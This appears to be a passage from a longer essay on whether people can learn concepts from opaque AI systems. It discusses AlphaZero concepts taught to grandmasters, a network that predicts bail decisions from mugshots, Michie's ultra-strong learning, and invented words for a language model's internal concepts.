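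Eamon Duede, one of the critics of machine-made proofs, had earlier defended opaque networks in "Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery" (2023). He distinguished between coming up with an idea and justifying it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and the dream's opacity doesn't matter because she can test the idea by experiment. On this view, a network's opacity does no harm if scientists use the network only to decide what to investigate.

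One of Duede's examples is a 2018 network that predicted where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained it on more than 131,000 pairs of earthquakes and aftershocks. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the stress measure seismologists commonly used. The researchers then found that its predictions closely followed the von Mises criterion, a formula engineers already used to predict when metal will bend permanently. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers did as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. A seismologist who had never seen the network could test the short formula on new earthquakes.

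Duede's defence of networks is consistent with his criticism of the Riemann proof. In the earthquake study, people took an idea from the network and justified it in their own terms, whereas they cannot follow the justification in Alpöge's proof.

The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, worries that this will become common in physics too. Grace Huckins quotes him in "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", an excerpt from her book in MIT Technology Review on 30 November 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his argument. He expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably soon, and finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He calls it the "dystopia of future science". Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale, likewise expects AI to design an experiment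 that people cannot comprehend, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

People already use things they cannot fully explain. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions take although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. But metformin came from a long series of human experiments, and the essay warns that AI discoveries could get lost in a mass of output that no institution can interpret.

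Krenn's own research gives some reason for hope. With Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, he used a search program to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce ("Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors", 2025). One design included a ring several kilometres long in which light circulated before leaving the detector. The physicists needed months to work out what the ring was for. They connected it with a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

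detektor.fm's *Forschung mit KI* describes three ways in which Krenn thinks AI can help science. It can act like a microscope, suggest ideas, or understand something itself. In a 2022 paper, he and his colleagues proposed that a machine would count as understanding something if it could pass that understanding on to a human expert. The detector program did not do this, since the physicists had to work out the purpose of the ring themselves. Krenn thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow. Been Kim has taken a more direct approach and tried to teach people some of what a network has learned.

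## Experiments in teaching and naming machine concepts

Kim and her colleagues chose chess for this attempt, partly because it is easy to check whether a pupil finds a particular move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe searching AlphaZero's network for concepts missing from human play and trying to teach some of them to grandmasters. McGrath and colleagues had used probes to find human concepts in AlphaZero, but those probes could not find concepts missing from human play, so the new study needed another method.

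### Searching for a concept nobody has named

Before each move, AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations and settles on one. If the reason for the choice is some concept, such as making the pieces more active, the network's activations should show more of that concept along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a direction v that separates the two lines:

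minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is a layer's activation after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line, and the dot is the inner product. Minimising the sum keeps most of the weights in v at zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as containing nothing irrelevant. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the left side must exceed the right by a fixed amount.

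Suppose a layer has three neurons and the required gap is 1. After one move, the activations are (2, 1, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 1.5) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The direction (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line 2 and the rejected line 1 after one move, then 3 and 1 after two, so it separates the lines at both steps. The direction (0, −0.5, −2) also works, with scores of −2.5 and −3.5, then −2 and −3. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1 in the first direction and 2.5 in the second, so the procedure picks the first.

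The layers the researchers studied have 16,384 neurons, so a single pair of lines leaves a vast number of directions possible. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding more rejected lines, some of which branch off from the preferred line a few moves later. They also used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so the concepts behind its different choices were likely to be advanced.

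Many of the directions still represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions that fitted the concept's direction. They chose as the student the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

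A student may improve just because its teacher plays better, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these learned the concept more slowly. Students trained on positions that exemplify the concept needed 50 passes through a small collection to reach a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The procedure removed 97.6% of the concepts with this rule for choosing the student.

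The second filter compared the remaining concepts with human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild the concept's direction from a number of human directions, k, and from the same number of AlphaZero directions:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

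If the errors were 0.30 and 0.25, the novelty would be 0.05. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The researchers found a further sign that AlphaZero's games contain something extra when they counted how many independent directions the activations occupied. In the 19th layer, activations from AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and those from human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The raw board positions occupied almost the same number (728 and 730), so the extra directions do not simply come from a wider variety of positions. They may instead come from the training, because AlphaZero learned from its own games and its network may draw finer distinctions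 in the kinds of positions that occur in them. A grandmaster could also understand an idea without ever having used it in a recorded game, and the novelty score would not reflect this.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers recruited four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion. According to Hewitt and colleagues, their titles were in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The test had three phases:

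1. The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They did not describe the concepts to the players or tell them which puzzles belonged together.

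| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16. They changed this to 7 of 15 in the published paper but still listed a gain of 6 points, which matches the older figure. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

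One grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that the published paper describes in detail. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5 and retreats it to e3 only after Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

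In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king, although players normally try to keep their king safe. After studying the solution, the grandmaster could explain that the queen move stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and put the queen on a better square for the later sacrifice. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "not natural".

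These are ordinary chess reasons for one move in one position. Stating the concept would mean saying what the two puzzles have in common, and nobody has done that precisely. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit thousands of positions in which AlphaZero plays something else, and they accept that it is not clear exactly what the examples share. They also graphed how the concept relates to ones that people have named, and found links to control of space and to recapturing material.

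A puzzle for another concept shows why players find such moves hard. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but no other plan keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

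### Other explanations for the improvement

The published paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net total of 11 puzzles must vary enough to make it at least 0.3. The average would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

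Neither version of the paper reports a comparison group that did not study the concepts. The grandmasters may have improved because they had become used to the puzzles or had learned to look for strange quiet moves. The researchers mention the second possibility and reply that top players already look for non-obvious moves. The tests on student networks suggest that the concern is still reasonable. Networks trained on one concept's positions did better than the comparison networks on random positions too, so they had learned something more general than the concept. As a control, another group of grandmasters could study random puzzles from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test.

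The study also counts an answer as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's move. A player might learn to guess AlphaZero's preferences without playing any better, or lose a point for a different move that was just as good. This makes no difference in the puzzle with the retreating queen, where only one plan keeps the advantage. For the other puzzles, an independent chess program could measure how much each answer marked wrong would have weakened the player's position.

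A more serious possibility is that the grandmasters lacked calculation rather than concepts. The bishop move to g5 works because of a queen sacrifice several moves later. A player who saw that sacrifice and judged it correctly could find the bishop move using ideas that every grandmaster has. The student networks are some evidence against this, since they learned to pick AlphaZero's moves without any search. But networks can look ahead a little within their layers, so this evidence doesn't rule the possibility out. The researchers could test it by giving players several hours per puzzle, or a program that checks their lines without suggesting moves, and seeing whether they find AlphaZero's moves without a lesson.

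The grandmasters also had limited time to study the solutions. The researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player who thinks the immediate bishop move is just as good could then find out what goes wrong.

Even a much larger version of the study could not show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people are unable to learn, because the first filter kept only candidates that passed an initial test of teachability. That filter removed almost all the candidates before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. Many of those were probably familiar ideas, accidents of one position or directions with no meaning. The filter would also have removed any unteachable concept, and nothing would have distinguished it from the other rejected candidates.

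The filter tested whether an earlier version of the same network could learn each concept. A concept that this network learns in 50 passes may still be very hard for people, and the filter may have removed concepts that people would find easy. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the concepts that passed, but each concept had only about four test puzzles, so the later puzzles could easily have happened to be harder.

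### Putting names to what a network sees in faces

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, a study of American courts, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to look at examples and say what they noticed. They trained a network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. The decision is supposed to depend on the risk the defendant poses, but the mugshot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation the researchers could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose faces the network rated most likely to lead to jail and the quarter it rated least likely, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

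The network predicts what judges do, not whether defendants are dangerous, so the pattern lies in the judges' behaviour. Most of the pattern was unfamiliar, since demographic facts, skin colour and the facial traits psychologists had studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. People who guessed the judge's decision from real mugshots did only modestly better than chance.

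Two real faces differ in so many ways that a person comparing them may notice something irrelevant. The researchers therefore made artificial pairs:

1. A program altered a mugshot to raise or lower the network's prediction as much as possible, while keeping the two versions alike in other ways.
2. Participants saw many such pairs and guessed which face the network rated more likely to lead to jail. They learned after each guess whether they were right and earned money for accuracy. Their success rate rose to nearly 70%.
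3. The participants described the difference in their own words.
4. Other people rated real mugshots for the feature that the participants had named, and the researchers compared the ratings with the network's predictions.
5. The researchers made new pairs in which the first feature stayed constant, and repeated the procedure.

In the first round, participants often said that one face looked better groomed; over 30% identified this feature, according to Bocconi University. In the second round, they noticed that one face was heavier, meaning wider or puffier. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness. People who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

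Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the two features explain far more of the network's predictions than all the other variables apart from gender. But if the features are unrelated and their effects add up, the best combination of the two would separate the top and bottom quarters by about √(5.5² + 7²) = 8.9 points, less than half the network's 20.4. Further rounds might reveal more features that people can name, but the remaining gap could also come from many differences too faint for anyone to notice.

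The researchers did not interpret the faces themselves, because they might have seen whatever they expected, as people do in inkblots. The fourth step also guards against this. The raters had only a description of the feature, and their ratings matched the network's predictions to some extent, so other people can apply the description without the network. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female retinas, by contrast, had also practised on examples.

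The ratings show a correlation, so judges might be responding to something else that goes along with grooming. The researchers checked substance abuse, mental health and social class, but none seemed to explain the correlation. They also asked ordinary people to judge defendants from criminal records and faces that a program had altered at random. These people more often chose to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy. This suggests that the features can influence a decision, although real judges may behave differently.

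### Michie's test

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, lists three requirements for the ultra-strong learner that Donald Michie described in 1988. The program must become better at predicting, and it must express what it has learned in symbols. People who study what it has expressed must also become better at the task than they would by studying the training examples alone.

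The chess study does not meet this standard. AlphaZero's only symbolic output was its moves, and nobody compared the grandmasters with players who had studied without AlphaZero's solutions.

Muggleton's group works with programs that learn logical rules from examples. Suppose such a program has to learn what a grandparent is from records that list only fathers and mothers. It could produce four rules, one each for a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. Or it could invent a relation, p, where X is p of Y if X is the father or mother of Y. One rule is then enough: X is a grandparent of Y if X is p of somebody who is p of Y. Great-grandparents would need eight rules without p, but only one, with an extra step, using p.

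The first experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* tested how well people understood programs with and without invented relations. Their understanding depended on the program's complexity and on whether the relations had meaningful names. A reader understands the grandparent rule immediately if it uses the name "parent", but has to work out what the relation means if it is called "p".

In the second experiment, participants could not work out one relation from examples, but they applied it correctly after reading the definition a program had learned. Thalmann thinks much of what seems mysterious in trained networks could be of this kind.

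The grandmasters, by contrast, seem to have improved after seeing examples, although nobody could give them a rule. A person can therefore learn a machine's pattern without being able to explain it, and can also follow a rule for a pattern that she would never have picked up by practice.

Rules can also do harm. In "Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning" (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Some participants received explanations based on a strategy that a program had learned. The explanations helped when the rules were short enough to take in and quick enough to carry out. Otherwise, participants did significantly worse than people who had practised without explanations, perhaps because they were trying to follow the program's rule instead of finding one that suited them. The researchers call these two limits a cognitive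 window, which closely resembles Michie's human window.

People may fail to understand a rule only because it was taught at the wrong time. In "Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching" (2023), Ai and colleagues taught beginners merge sort, which splits a list, sorts the parts and merges them. The beginners understood the method better when they learned the simpler ideas first, and some rediscovered the general strategy of dividing a problem into parts. One confusing explanation is therefore weak evidence that people cannot understand a pattern.

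Schut and colleagues could adapt their study to test directly whether grandmasters can articulate the concepts. They already asked the grandmasters to summarise their thinking at each stage. After the second phase, each player could also write a page of advice about one concept. Another grandmaster could then read it and attempt the new puzzles without seeing any examples. If the reader improved more than someone who had read general advice about unusual moves, the first player would have put at least part of the concept into words.

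### New words for machine concepts

Writing such advice might require words that chess does not have. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent new words, or neologisms, for the concepts that machines use. Chess players have already done this for their own concepts, such as "fork" for one piece attacking two others at once. Without that word, they would have to describe the idea each time they discussed it.

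A useful word leaves out the right amount of detail. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would rarely be useful, while a word like "thing" is so broad that it conveys almost nothing. A complete description of a network's arithmetic is likewise too specific, and a list of its inputs and outputs leaves out too much. A new word can also combine with existing ones. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat" with little help.

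New words might also make researchers more careful. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that seemed to track whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. That label encourages people to assume that the neuron tracks what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would use a separate word, sentiment_M, for the machine's version, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept.

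They accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. A new word succeeds only if learners can grasp the concept, and they explain this limit with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of what a learner can do with help but not alone. This is why the chess study used world champions. They call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", but by the definition Ayonrinde and Jaburi use, a concept that people can learn is not alien.

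Besides the objection that a long description in existing words would do, Hewitt and colleagues answer three others:

- **Larger models will come to share our concepts.** They reply that the gap may have seemed to shrink while machines were catching up with people, but that it will widen as machines overtake them. This assumes that superhuman ability comes from unfamiliar concepts, although it can also come from calculation.
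- **A complete map of a network's circuits would be enough.** They doubt that such maps can keep up with the growth of networks, and think that even a complete one might not bring understanding.
- **The best explanation is the most exact one.** They reply that there is no obvious level at which to stop, since one could go on from circuits to computer code, silicon and finally atoms.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model. A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a new word with its own embedding and included the word in instructions to the model. Using pairs of answers in which one fitted the word's intended meaning better, they trained only the new embedding to make the better answer more likely. In a model with 4 billion weights and embeddings of 2,560 numbers, this would train fewer than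 one number for every million weights.

One of the researchers' new words controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both stood for human concepts that the researchers wanted the model to follow. A third word, good_M, stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. A person can put good_M into an instruction and read the answers, but she has to work out for herself what they have in common, much as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

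The follow-up, "Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization" (2025), asked models to explain their new words. A model trained on incorrect answers said the new word meant a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the new word in an instruction with its description and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

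Some descriptions passed this check even though they made little sense to people. A model that had learned a word for one-sentence answers gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

A description can therefore work on a model without being informative to a person. A stricter test would give the description to someone who had not seen the training examples, ask them to write answers that fit it, and compare those answers with the examples. The description of the word for incorrect answers might well fail this test. A person trying to write incomplete, incoherent or meaningless answers would probably produce vague or broken sentences, even though an incorrect answer can be complete and clear.
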